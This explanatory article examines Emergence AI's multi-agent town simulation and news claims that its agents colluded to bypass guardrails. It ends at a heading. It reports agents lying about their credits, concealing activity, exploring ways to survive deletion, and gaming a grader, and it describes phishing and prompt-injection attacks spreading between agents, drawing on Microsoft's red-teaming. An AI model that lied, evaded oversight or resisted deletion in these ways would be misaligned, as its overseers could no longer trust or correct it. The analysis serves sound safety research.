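# Collusion among AI agents in Emergence World 2's simulated cyberattacks

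## What Emergence AI tested and what was reported

Emergence World 2 is an experiment on how AI agents behave in groups. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so it can act as well as answer. In the summer of 2026, the New York company Emergence AI put groups of ten agents into simulated towns, left them to run their own affairs for 16 days, and exposed them to phishing and false information during that time. It published the results on 15 September 2026. That day, Angelo (2026) reported on the news site Semafor, in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, that the company had run eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo wrote that the agents "can easily team up to get around safety restrictions".

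Agents somewhere in eight towns got round a rule, but whether they did so "easily" depends on how often they tried, how often they failed, and what sort of rule it was. "Collude" is also a strong word, because it means that two or more agents act on a shared plan to do what their operator (the person or company running them) has forbidden.

### The vocabulary

If you ask a chatbot for the next train to Boston, it gives you a time. An agent can also buy the ticket and remember next month that you like a window seat. This matters for security because someone who fools an agent may get a payment, a file or a password, rather than just a wrong sentence.

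A guardrail is anything meant to keep an agent from forbidden acts. The company that makes the model can train it to decline certain requests, the operator can write a rule into the agent's instructions, or software around the agent can enforce a limit. Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices. Its instructions might tell it to ask before paying more than $1,000, or the bank might block any larger payment until a manager signs. Both are guardrails, but the agent may find a reason to ignore the instruction, and it can't get past the bank's block that way. So a report that agents "bypassed guardrails" could mean that they disobeyed a rule or that they got around a control designed to make the act impossible.

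Phishing is the use of a deceptive message to get someone to give up access, money or information, such as an email that appears to come from your bank and asks you to confirm your password. Prompt injection is a related attack specific to language models. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the model reads for some other purpose, and the model follows it as if the operator had written it. For example, a shopping assistant might read a product page that tells assistants to recommend this product above all others, and do so. Unlike phishing, prompt injection doesn't require the victim to believe something false. With agents the two attacks overlap, because an agent receives both its operator's orders and a stranger's email as text.

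A shock event is an attack or disruption that the researchers inject without warning. Many firms do something similar when their IT departments send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Emergence AI calls these events "black swans", a phrase that usually means rare events that nobody saw coming. The phrase fits phishing badly, because real companies face phishing all the time and only the inhabitants of the simulated town are surprised by it.

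### The company and the first study

Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence AI, previously worked at IBM Research. In *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)*, a July 2026 interview with the French business site JDN, he described the company as a research-minded laboratory working on autonomous AI, mainly for use inside businesses. The company also sells such systems. The web page for *EMERGENCE WORLD*, its post introducing the simulation, advertises "mission-critical agentic infrastructure for enterprise".

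In comments to JDN, Nitta asked whether systems built only on language models can work alone for long periods, pursuing their goals while still following the rules. Nitta said current systems can do some tasks on their own but fail at others. To find out more, the company gives agents roles, rules of conduct and tools, places them in a virtual world, and watches them for about two weeks.

Emergence AI's simulation ran for two weeks. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* explains that most tests of agents last hours or days and are tightly controlled, while Emergence AI's platform gives its agents live news and weather and lets them affect one another. The company likens the ordinary tests to exams and its own to observation in the real world. A two-week simulation can show what an agent picks up from its neighbours in the second week, which a short test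 would miss, but it is harder to repeat. A single run can't show whether the same models would produce the same outcome again.

The first study, published in May 2026, ran for 15 days and had five worlds, each a simulated town with its own group of agents. Four worlds each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth was a mixed world, whose agents ran on models from different companies. All five had the same roles and starting conditions, but their outcomes differed widely. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported that Claude had been the safest, and that Grok's agents had committed 180 crimes and died out within four days.

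According to the trade publication Verdict, Emergence AI concluded from its first study that safeguards inside the model are insufficient for autonomous systems in the real world. It called for "stronger guardrails grounded in formal verification", which means mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The company therefore already believed, before it attacked any agents in Emergence World 2, that training alone would not control agents' behavior. It had an interpretation ready for the new results, though that is no reason to discount them.

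### What changed in Emergence World 2

The second experiment began on 29 June 2026. If all its worlds started that day, the sixteenth day was 14 July, two months before publication. Nitta told JDN that the characters and their roles were the same as in the first study, including a scientist, an explorer, a mediator of conflicts and a resource strategist. The researchers added three model families to Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT, namely the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek and the French Mistral. They also added the shock events.

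Emergence World 2 added attacks, but it also used new models and ran a day longer than the first study, so differences between the two studies can't be attributed to the attacks alone. A better comparison is within Emergence World 2, between an agent's conduct before and after a shock, or between worlds that had the same shock.

News reports of the experiment disagree on the number of worlds. Semafor counted eight, while Bloomberg counted seven identical worlds, each running on a different AI, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarized Bloomberg's account of the release for Chinese readers in *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*.

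The count of eight worlds looks right. *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), on TIC's en la Web, also describes eight parallel worlds with the same ten agents in each, and the Spanish blogger who wrote it had read Emergence AI's own report. Bloomberg's count of seven matches the number of model families that Nitta listed in July. Both counts make sense if Emergence AI ran seven worlds with one model family each and an eighth with several, since its first study also included a mixed world. This is an inference from the numbers.

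"Identical" refers to the starting conditions. Every town has the same ten agents, who have different jobs, but a different model runs them in each town. The models can be compared only because of this setup.

### What Bloomberg reported

Semafor led with agents working together against their restrictions, while Bloomberg listed more behaviors and had a different emphasis. After Emergence AI introduced the shock events, the researchers said, the agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to understand, and tried to conceal their activities. Agents also lied and stole. In one scenario, they accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their own. When they believed that humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion.

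The reported behaviours are not equally serious, and they don't all suggest the same explanation. The vote is the most lurid but in some respects the most innocent, because the voters acted on a falsehood they had heard from their neighbours. That doesn't require a plot. It looks more like conformity, where an agent goes along with the group without any shared plan, and "social pressure" suggests the same. Concealment fits Semafor's word better, since an agent has little reason to hide what its rules allow. The summary says that agents "explored" surviving deletion, but it does not report that any did survive it.

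The agents did these things after the shocks, but that order alone doesn't show that the shocks were the cause. To show that, one would want a comparison with a town without shocks, or at least a clear record of the same agents behaving differently the day before.

*AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a longer piece by 杨 for the same Chinese service, set the results beside two other events. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had joined others in the industry in calling for slower development of the most advanced models until more oversight and safety measures were in place. Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents had accidentally broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That break-in happened on a real company's systems, whereas Emergence World 2 took place in a simulated town that its makers could switch off, so its results apply to cases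 like Hugging Face only to the extent that agents behave the same way in both settings.

### The language that observers could not follow

Many newspapers skipped the cyberattacks and led with the agents' language. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) stressed that agents had coined terms and conventions without being told to. In Argentina's La Nación, Fernández de Lis's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (2026) added that the agents had invented the language to exclude humans.

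TIC's en la Web, citing Emergence AI's report, says that human observers failed to understand up to about 55% of the messages in the Gemini world of Emergence World 2. The share was around 50% in the GPT world, above 40% in the Claude world and roughly 20% in the DeepSeek world. It was under 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds, so the phrase "the agents developed a language" barely applies to those two. The blog gives no figure for Grok, whose world did not last half the experiment.

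SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) disputes the popular claim that they did. Its best example is a phrase that an agent running on a Mistral model wrote to its colleagues, "The ledger remembers". The agent meant that the town keeps a record of what each agent does, which others will consult and which builds the agent's reputation. Other agents used the phrase more than five thousand times, though no researcher had written it or asked for it. The phrase isn't secret, since anyone can learn what it means in a minute. People who work together also shorten what they say, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts and found them "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien". His comparison is evidence that the transcripts are obscure, but not that the agents meant to hide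 anything.

The timing also raises doubts about the shock explanation. SmarterArticles reports that the agents began producing shorthand within days of entering their towns, while the Bloomberg summary places the language after the shock events. Both can be true if the first shocks came early, or if the agents were already using shorthand and used more of it under attack. In the second case, the shorthand couldn't have started as a response to the attacks.

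The language still makes the agents harder to oversee, whatever they were using it for. Emergence AI could read every message in the Gemini world but could not understand about half of them. As Nitta said of the language, "Observability is not the same thing as understandability". An operator in that position cannot tell from the transcript alone whether two agents have agreed to break a rule, and has to look at what the agents did.

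## How the simulated world runs and where its rules are enforced

Emergence AI's agents can act only by calling tools, which are commands that the software carries out for them. Speaking to a neighbour, voting and setting fire to the library are all tool calls. The software logs every call, so Emergence AI can look up what its agents did. The company's 2026 paper, by Deepak Akkil and colleagues, describes the platform as it stood for the first study.

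Emergence World 2 seems to have kept most of the first study's design. The agents' roles stayed the same, and Nitta told JDN in July that they had about a hundred tools, including ones for writing a blog, voting on laws, hitting one another and starting fires. 杨's account of the results mentions no change to the town's written rules, software checks or measures of conduct, though a news story would hardly go into such detail. The measures had already changed once, from nine on an earlier Emergence AI project page to eleven in the paper. The paper's description of the first study therefore probably applies to Emergence World 2 as well, but this is not certain.

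### One agent's turn

At the start of each resident's turn, the software puts together a long text called the system prompt, which the model reads before it does anything. Part of the text is the same for every resident, and the rest comes from a database that holds the state of the town. The prompt for Flora, the town's resource strategist, gives the time and the weather (both copied from New York), the town's landmarks, where the other nine residents are, and roughly how much money each of them has. It also contains her job description and personality, the number of unread messages she has, and four gauges from 0 to 100 for energy, knowledge, self-care and influence.

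Emergence AI begins Flora's prompt by stating that Flora is an AI, and later in the prompt names the model that runs it.

Flora then picks a tool, sees the result and picks another, until it calls the tool that ends the turn. That last call includes two or three words on Flora's mood, such as "quietly content". The software discards anything that Flora writes outside a tool call. If Flora writes that it is going to the town hall but doesn't call the walking tool, it stays where it is.

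On the first day of the first study's Claude world, Flora proposed a tax on residents who did nothing. The proposal needed a title, a text and the votes of six other agents. Flora's job description includes lobbying agents face to face beforehand, which is one way to get those votes. Six agents voted for the tax, and it passed.

### What an agent remembers

A language model remembers nothing from earlier turns unless it is given the information again, so the platform stores three kinds of memory for each agent. The event record is a timestamped list of what the agent saw, did and said. The software writes it automatically, and the agent searches it by calling a tool. The agent writes the diary itself to summarise events for later use. The relationship labels record how the agent regards each neighbour, such as "collaborator" or "rival", along with a level of trust and a count of their interactions.

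Suppose Anvil, the town's engineer, steals from Flora on Monday. The event record holds the theft, and Flora's diary holds Flora's interpretation of it. If Flora labels Anvil a rival, that label appears in Flora's prompt every turn, even if Flora doesn't look up the reason. Grudges and friendships can therefore last for two weeks.

The prompt also includes short summaries of older events and conversations, and a list of convictions that the platform calls the agent's "soul". The agent writes these convictions itself, and they rank above everything else in the prompt. Agents can also delete memories, and two agents standing together can copy a memory from one to the other. An agent that accepts a false claim, such as one in a phishing message, can therefore keep rereading it for days and pass it on to other agents.

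### Choosing a tool and getting it past the software

The catalogue has more than 120 tools, but an agent never sees them all at once. About 30 are always available, including those for walking, sending messages, keeping a diary and running code. About 40 more appear when they seem relevant to the agent's recent reasoning, such as the tools for hugging, punching or posting on the town's billboard. Up to 50 depend on circumstances. An agent can do research only in the library and file a complaint only at the police station, and it can accept an invitation only if it has one. Some joint activities require the other agent's consent.

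When an agent calls a tool, a check in the software called a runtime gate first tests whether the tool's conditions hold. If they don't, nothing happens, whatever the agent reasons or asserts. The gate doesn't stop an agent from falsely claiming that the action went through. In the mixed world of the first study, Genome, the town's scientist, tried to pay another agent one credit, and the software blocked the payment because Genome didn't have enough. Two seconds later Genome announced that it had sent the credit.

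The paper is inconsistent about where agents can make proposals and vote. According to its text, they must be at the town hall, but its catalogue of the most-used tools lists no condition for either action. If the catalogue is right, agents could vote from anywhere.

Agents can also add tools to the catalogue. An agent writes the code, the town votes on it, a reviewer looks for bugs and security holes, and an administrator registers the tool for general use. The reviewer and the administrator are language models that don't live in the town. Their approval depends on judgment, which can be wrong in ways that a check on a bank balance can't. This hardly mattered in the first study, where agents across all five worlds added a total of two tools and used them nine times.

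The log holds every action, line of dialogue, memory, vote and proposal. It includes whispers and diary entries, so Emergence AI can read every channel the agents have. The paper's list of what the platform logs does not mention a model's reasoning before it picks a tool. To show that two agents had a plan, a researcher would have to find it in their messages, diaries or to-do lists.

### Energy, credits and votes

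Flora's energy runs down constantly, and if it reaches zero, Flora dies. To recharge, Flora has to go home and spend credits, the town's money, of which each agent starts with three. At regular intervals the agents gather at a landmark called the Victory Arch to present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. Each presentation must include evidence, such as a blog post or the output of a program. An agent that doesn't win a grant can ask a neighbour for credits or steal them.

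So an agent's survival depends partly on what its neighbours think of it, which gives it a reason to beg for credits or to pretend it is short of them. Emergence AI found that the most common provable lie in the first study was an agent's claim that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The Claude world, which had no crimes, had 18 confirmed cases of this lie, more than any other world.

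Agents also read in their prompt that they lose energy and influence faster if they only talk and watch, which adds to the pressure. An agent that pays a company's invoices doesn't die if it loses its colleagues' approval, so some of what happened in these towns may result from their economy and tell us little about how agents would behave in offices. But the pressure doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5-mini's agents in the first study committed only two crimes even though they all died within seven days, according to Emergence AI's May post.

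Agents govern the town by vote, and a proposal needs 70% to pass, or seven votes when there are ten agents. The proposer automatically counts as one vote, which is why Flora needed six others. Any four agents can block a proposal by withholding their votes. The rule is less clear once agents start to die, because the town's constitution requires 70% of all agents, but according to another passage in the paper, only eligible agents who are present vote. If only living agents count, a town with three survivors needs all three votes, since two out of three is 67%.

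A successful proposal can amend the town's constitution, move credits, register a tool, create an agent or permanently delete one. In the first study, Mira, the behaviour analyst, cast the deciding vote for its own deletion.

Under the first study's rules, agents could delete another agent by vote. If Emergence World 2 kept those rules, the agents that voted to "kill" a neighbour based on a falsehood made a bad decision but broke no rule, so the vote by itself can't be a case of collusion against a guardrail.

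### Three layers of guardrail

Angelo wrote in Semafor's report on Emergence World 2 that agents can "escape the limits placed on them". Some limits in these towns are much easier to escape than others. An agent inclined to burn down the library could face three kinds of guardrail: its model's training, the town's written rules and the gates in the software.

The model's training is the hardest to judge. Only the model differed between the worlds of the first study, so large differences in conduct probably reflect the models and how their makers trained them. But the training that AI companies use to make models refuse to help real arsonists isn't meant to keep a character in a game from burning a make-believe library, and the same models will write a crime novel. An agent that has just read that it lives in a civilization of AI agents may therefore commit arson there without going against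 its training.

Emergence AI says that the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and the hoarding of resources. However, none of the original constitution's five articles bans theft, violence or arson. They cover amendments, the duty to take part in public life, contribution, identity and the credit economy. The second and third articles also conflict, because silence violates an agent's civic duty under the second but is allowed under the third. Agents could add articles, and in some worlds they did.

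The system prompt calls physical violence criminal and theft illegal, and the descriptions of the punching and stealing tools repeat this. The ban on arson appears only in the arson tool's description. The paper lists deception among the prohibited acts in one place, but in another groups it with conduct that breaks no explicit rule.

Some of the wording can also make the rules seem less strict. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise an agent's influence, just before it calls violence criminal. Theft is illegal but also "not recommended", and it may harm an agent's relationships if others find out. The arson tool comes with the advice to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

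The job descriptions go further by telling the conflict mediator to create conflict, and they suggest physical confrontation as one way to do it. They tell the intelligence specialist to take what it can and to trade, expose or weaponize what it learns. Emergence AI deliberately left the criminal tools in to give agents real moral dilemmas and see what they would do. That is reasonable to study, but breaking rules like these is less surprising than disobeying a plain order.

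The gates are firm, but in the first study they checked whether an act was possible and ignored whether it was allowed:

| Act | Written rule | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Punching an agent | Criminal, in the prompt and the tool description | Both agents are in the same place |
| Stealing credits | Illegal, in the prompt and the tool description | The thief is close to the victim |
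| Burning a building | An extreme crime, in the tool description | The agent is at the building |
| Paying another agent | Allowed | The payer has enough credits |
| Lying | Unclear | Nothing about whether the statement is true |

An agent can steal only when it is close to its victim, and it cannot talk its way past that check. The rules forbid theft, but the simulation still allows it once the agent is close enough. Emergence AI could have prevented theft by removing the tool for stealing or by requiring a permission that no agent held.

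An agent can burn the library by ignoring a written rule, but to make a payment from an empty account it would have to get around the software. The paper reports no case of an agent getting around the software in the first study.

### The case for gates

Emergence AI's case for stronger guardrails outside the model is partly mathematical. The paper cites a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model without safety training has any chance of producing some behaviour, some prompt of limited length will bring it out. It also cites a 2025 proof by Ball and colleagues that filtering out harmful prompts is computationally intractable under standard assumptions in cryptography. Training and filters can therefore make misuse harder but can't rule it out. A gate refuses a forbidden call however the model behaves.

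This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but it doesn't show that training usually fails. In the first study, Claude's agents had a working arson tool for 15 days and never used it. The study also didn't test how much gates would help, because every world had the same ones. To find out, Emergence AI would have to run the same model in two towns, one with the arson tool open to everyone and one with it locked.

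The paper calls the town's own gates weak and recommends stronger ones, such as requiring a signed authorization before a tool will run. A strong gate could prevent two agents from carrying out a theft, but it would do little to stop them from planning it. Agents make plans with the same tools they use for ordinary conversation, and a company can't block those tools without stopping the agents from working together.

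### How Emergence AI counts misconduct

The paper scores each world on eleven indicators. They cover how many agents survive, how many crimes they commit, how they vote, how widely they explore the town and its tools, how much they publish, what relationships they declare, how evenly they share credits, how many articles they add to the constitution, how often they lie or otherwise misbehave without committing a crime, and how many tools they create.

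Crimes are the easiest to count. The paper's definition covers punches, thefts and fires that an agent carried out, and each one appears in the log. Failed attempts are excluded, so an agent that tried ten times to rob someone who had already walked away would have no crimes counted against it. This makes sense for measuring damage, but it leaves out some useful information about guardrails.

The paper's breakdown of the first study's mixed world includes a threat among the risk researcher Kade's three violations, although the definition leaves out threats. The breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, while Emergence AI's May post gives 352 for the same world. The two figures may come from different runs, since Emergence AI ran each set-up several times, or from different definitions of a crime.

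Lies are harder to find, because agents tell them through ordinary speech. For the first study, Emergence AI had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of fifty and flag any that looked deceptive. The researchers then checked the flagged actions against the records. If an agent says it has no credits, for example, the ledger shows whether that is true.

The check removed about half of the 81 flags across the five worlds, leaving 39 confirmed lies. Another 11 flags came from experiments in the Claude world, where agents openly planned to spread false claims to see how the town would react. The researchers found 14 false alarms and could not settle the remaining 17 cases. In some of the false alarms, the classifier had flagged honest agents as lying when they reported a real theft or fire.

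These numbers also depend on how one counts. A lie told to five neighbours produces five flags, and the Claude world's 29 flags came from about six episodes. The classifier must also have missed some cases. It received only the first 300 characters of an action's details, and when a batch failed, all fifty actions in it counted as innocent. Because the classifier belongs to the same family as the model that ran the Gemini world, it may have flagged too few actions there.

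The vote-buying results are the most useful for judging claims of collusion. In the Grok world of the first study, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. When the researchers compared the offers with the payments and votes, they could confirm only two vote deals across all five worlds, one of which ended with the recipient returning the money. No bribe went through. Judged by its messages alone, the Grok town would have seemed thoroughly corrupt, but its agents mostly talked about deals without making them. The same could be true of agents that talk about getting round a guardrail together.

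### Why no indicator shows collusion

None of the eleven indicators measures collusion. The closest is the voting indicator, which records the share of votes in favour of proposals. The paper treats anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and in the Claude world of the first study the share was 98%. That percentage would be the same whether the agents agreed with the proposals, went along with their neighbours or made a pact beforehand. The relationship labels don't show collusion either, because "collaborator" could also describe an honest colleague.

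The classifier for lies isn't suited to finding collusion because it classifies each action within a batch of fifty. If two agents made a plan on Tuesday and acted on it on Friday, the plan and the action probably wouldn't be in the same batch.

Researchers could still look for collusion in the log. Only one vote deal in the first study was kept by both sides. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome each promised to support the other's proposal, and both did. The researchers could confirm this because they had the promises and the votes. The swap was a shared plan, but it doesn't meet the definition of collusion because the paper classes vote-buying as questionable conduct that breaks no explicit rule. A researcher could search for forbidden plans the same way, by looking for a message in which two agents agree to a theft, then the theft, then a payment that splits the proceeds.

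Emergence AI lists collusion among the harmful behaviours that long experiments with groups of agents might reveal, but the paper gives no count of it for the first study. Unless the company added a measure of collusion for Emergence World 2, the claim that agents colluded there is based on particular episodes in which someone read the messages and judged that the agents shared a plan.

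## How an attack on one agent reaches the others

A group of agents can do serious harm without any of them planning it. If one agent believes a false story and repeats it, its neighbours may act on it in good faith, until most of a town is doing the same harmful thing. In a quick reading of the log, this looks much like collusion. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to trace the story from agent to agent.

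In its May paper on the platform, Emergence AI wrote that an attack should reveal whether one agent withstands it, whether the damage spreads, how the group notices and recovers, and where the group's hidden tipping points are.

### The attacks in Emergence World 2

Bloomberg's account of Emergence World 2, which 杨 retold in Chinese, mentions two kinds of shock event, phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns. 杨 gives no dates or targets and doesn't say how many agents fell for the messages. The outcomes appear in a single list for all the worlds, so readers can't work out how often the attacks succeeded or judge how alarming the results are.

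According to the May paper, the platform can also simulate an agent that goes rogue or tries to impersonate and manipulate the others. It can target particular agents with phishing, prompt injection or a privacy breach, and it can subject a whole town to a sudden shortage or an infrastructure failure. These are things the software could do as of May, and they don't show that any such event happened in Emergence World 2.

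A phishing message may reach only one of the ten agents, and then it endangers the others only if that agent passes something on, whereas a shortage affects all ten at once. Emergence World 2 added a reputation system, along with a central bank and a market for attention, according to SmarterArticles. These additions gave the agents new reasons to listen to one another. It is sensible for an agent to trust a well-regarded neighbour, but that trust can mislead it if the neighbour is wrong.

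### The vote to "kill" a neighbour

In Emergence World 2, the agents that voted to "kill" a neighbour acted on an unchecked, false claim from other agents. 杨's story doesn't identify the town, the victim or the claim, and it gives no vote count. If the town still had ten agents and kept the first study's 70% threshold, the motion would have needed seven votes to pass.

The most important missing detail is where the falsehood began. The researchers may have planted it, in which case the agents that passed it on may all have believed it. Or an agent may have made it up to get rid of a rival, since Fernández de Lis reports deliberate deception in the same experiment. Either way, the vote could have happened without collusion. It would start to look like collusion if two or more agents knew the claim was false and agreed to spread it anyway.

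Emergence AI could probably settle this by tracing the claim back through its log. Outsiders can't yet do the same with the full record. SmarterArticles reported in September that the company had published replays of each world but not the complete transcripts of tool calls. Emergence AI also ran each world of the second experiment only once, as Baronchelli (2026) pointed out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*.

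### From one inbox to a group decision

An invented case shows where such a story could be stopped. Suppose Anvil, the engineer, gets a warning, apparently from the central bank, that Flora has been draining other agents' accounts. Anvil believes it and tells the neighbours, and by Friday the town has voted to delete Flora.

The bank never sent the message, so the simplest remedy is to check the sender before delivery. Baronchelli describes agents in OpenAI's evaluations that discovered a shared message board and ran into impersonators there. Some of them began, on their own, to sign their messages cryptographically, attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Signatures would reveal that the message isn't from the bank, but they wouldn't catch the false story once Anvil believes it and repeats it, because that message really does come from Anvil.

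Next, Anvil has to believe the message, or at least act as if it were true. Agents elsewhere have made this mistake. In *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a case involving an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for building personal assistants. In a broader test, the research group Bau Lab (2026) put six agents on a live Discord server and gave them their own email accounts and files. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Some made harmless requests, while others posed as the agents' owners or slipped them malicious instructions. The group recorded ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour.

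Neither result shows how often an ordinary phishing message works. Researchers who keep probing a system until it breaks learn how many ways it can be broken, but not the failure rate per message.

Even if each agent rarely falls for an attack, the chance that at least one in a group does can be high. Suppose an attack reaches all ten agents, and each independently falls for it 5% of the time. The probability that all ten resist is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about 40% of attacks would fool at least one agent. A company that had tested its agent alone and found that it resisted 95% of attacks might not expect this.

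Anvil could have avoided the mistake by checking the claim, but it matters whom an agent asks. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how the company's researchers attacked an internal platform to find its weaknesses. The platform had more than 100 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT models and each acting for a person. They posted in a forum, sent private messages and traded goods, and they had weeks of shared history by the time the tests began. In one test, the researchers used three accounts with official-sounding names, which vouched for one another, to ask agents about an audit that didn't exist.

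Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been corresponding with, a summary of each conversation, and the number of messages. These agents had tried to be careful by getting a second opinion, but it came from the attacker. Others saw the problem, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Anvil would need to consult something the attacker doesn't control, such as the bank's own ledger.

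If it doesn't, the claim may end up in its memory. In the same Microsoft test, one agent added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, making it part of the agent's standing instructions. An agent could limit this sort of damage by recording where a claim came from. For example, Anvil could store "A message signed 'the bank' accuses Flora", which is true even though Flora is innocent, instead of "Flora steals", which is false and gives Anvil no reason to doubt it later.

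Recording sources would also help with cleanup, because an operator who discovered the phishing could find and remove the memories that came from it. The operator should then check that the memories are gone. *Agents of Chaos*, the report on the Bau Lab experiment, describes agents that said they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible.

### How a claim passes between agents

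When Anvil tells the others about Flora, they hear a warning from a colleague but never see the original message, so they can't notice that its address was wrong. Microsoft Research observed this loss of information when its researchers asked one agent to find out about another agent's user under a friendly pretext. The first agent wrote its own warmer, longer request instead of forwarding the original, and nothing in it pointed back to the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation.

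Another of Microsoft's tests most resembles the vote in Emergence World 2. The researchers got one agent to falsely claim on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few more agents to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from its author. Some agents supplied their own evidence, such as a false report that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

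The invented evidence is the worrying part, because an agent that arrived late and read the whole thread would have found several apparent witnesses, each making the original claim look more credible. The researchers encouraged the pile-on by prompting a few agents, so the 299 comments don't show how far a single false post would spread unaided. The agents also didn't vote on the accused. But the 42 agents involved were a large share of the somewhat over 100 on the platform, and most of them can't have been among the few prompted.

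A message can also keep spreading without anyone's help once it has been sent. In a test with six agents, the Microsoft researchers sent one agent a message asking it to reveal private data and forward the message. All six agents did both. The message then came back to where it had started and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the agents' owners paid for.

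The chain stopped only when the agents reached their limit on actions. This crude safeguard came too late to protect anyone's data, but it worked without any agent having to recognise the attack. A limit on how many times a message can be passed on would have ended the chain sooner. However, a limit has to cover the channel the attack uses. The platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, and that didn't prevent the pile-on in the comments.

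People would have little time to step in. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37 of them. Then one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had got the remaining 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure. Because the trick did work, the case shows how fast information can spread among agents, but not how readily they believe false claims. If a false claim about Flora spread at that pace, it could go round the town in about half an hour.

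### Why ten votes are not ten opinions

The vote is the last chance to save Flora. Requiring seven votes out of ten protects well against one agent's mistake if the agents decide independently.

Suppose each of ten agents independently favours the deletion with probability 0.55, and the motion needs at least seven votes to pass. The chance of exactly *k* votes in favour is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of ten, times 0.55ᵏ, times 0.45¹⁰⁻ᵏ. This gives 0.166, 0.076, 0.021 and 0.003 for seven, eight, nine and ten votes, or about 27% in total. If each agent favours the deletion with probability 0.7, the total is about 65%. A rumour that makes each agent somewhat more hostile to Flora can therefore more than double the chance that the motion passes.

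If the proposer automatically votes in favor, as in the first study, the motion needs votes from six of the other nine agents, and the two figures rise to 36% and 73%. If Flora is also certain to vote against its own deletion, they fall to 22% and 55%.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that agents are independent. Agents in a town are not, because they talk to one another and, in a single-model world, wording that fools one is more likely to fool the rest.

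In the extreme case, a shared model would make all ten agents always react alike. At the 5% rate from the phishing example, each attack would then have a 5% chance of fooling all ten and would otherwise fool none. Compared with agents that react independently, the chance of at least one victim drops from 40% to 5%, but the chance that seven or more agents fall for the same message rises from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 20. The average number of victims stays at half an agent per attack. A shared model therefore makes failures rarer but much larger, and a seven-vote rule protects only against failures that involve fewer than seven agents.

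The effect on a vote depends on how popular the motion already was:

| Chance that each agent favours the motion | Motion passes if agents decide independently | Motion passes if all ten always vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% |

Voting alike helps motions that would otherwise usually fail and slightly hurts those that were almost sure to pass. A baseless motion to delete a neighbour hopefully belongs in the top row, where the difference is very large. Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns, because agents with different jobs and memories won't always react identically, even when they share a model.

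Shared messages work differently. If a phishing message reaches all ten agents at once, later gossip can't change whether anyone fell for it, so the 40% stays the same. Gossip can still increase the number of victims, because each agent that believes the story can persuade others. In a vote, gossip changes the probabilities, as in the step from 0.55 to 0.7. It can also lower them if an agent that has checked the ledger defends Flora.

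A group of agents won't necessarily be worse than its members, but there is good reason not to judge it by them. Baronchelli and colleagues found in 2025 that a population of language-model agents could develop a collective bias that its members did not show on their own. In a later study, they varied the number of agents and found that group size could strengthen, create or reverse a bias. These experiments were about which conventions a group settles on and didn't involve attacks, but they suggest that the 0.55 one might measure by questioning each agent alone could be the wrong number to use in the calculation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues likewise argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of agents fail in ways that can't be reduced to the failures of single agents.

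The town's software could make the vote safer even if the agents' judgment didn't improve. For example, it could delay a deletion by a day or require the accuser to cite a ledger entry. Requiring more votes would help less, because in the extreme case where all ten agents vote alike, even requiring unanimity wouldn't change the outcome.

Some groups also become harder to fool. During the tests by Microsoft Research, one agent began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions only told it in general terms to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers became more cautious before anyone had attacked them. Only a few agents started this change, and Microsoft gives no figures for how much it reduced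 the attacks' success. But the warnings spread through the same forum as the false accusation, and agents that repeated them were again relying on their peers.

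## How agents combined to get around their guardrails

Suppose Anvil and Flora each steal credits from Genome on the same day. They may have agreed the day before to do it. Flora may have seen Anvil steal and joined in, or Anvil may have told Flora, falsely, that Genome owed them both money. Or perhaps neither knew about the other's theft, and both run on a model that tends to steal when short of credits. The same two thefts would appear in the log in all four cases, but only the first case is collusion.

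### What collusion requires

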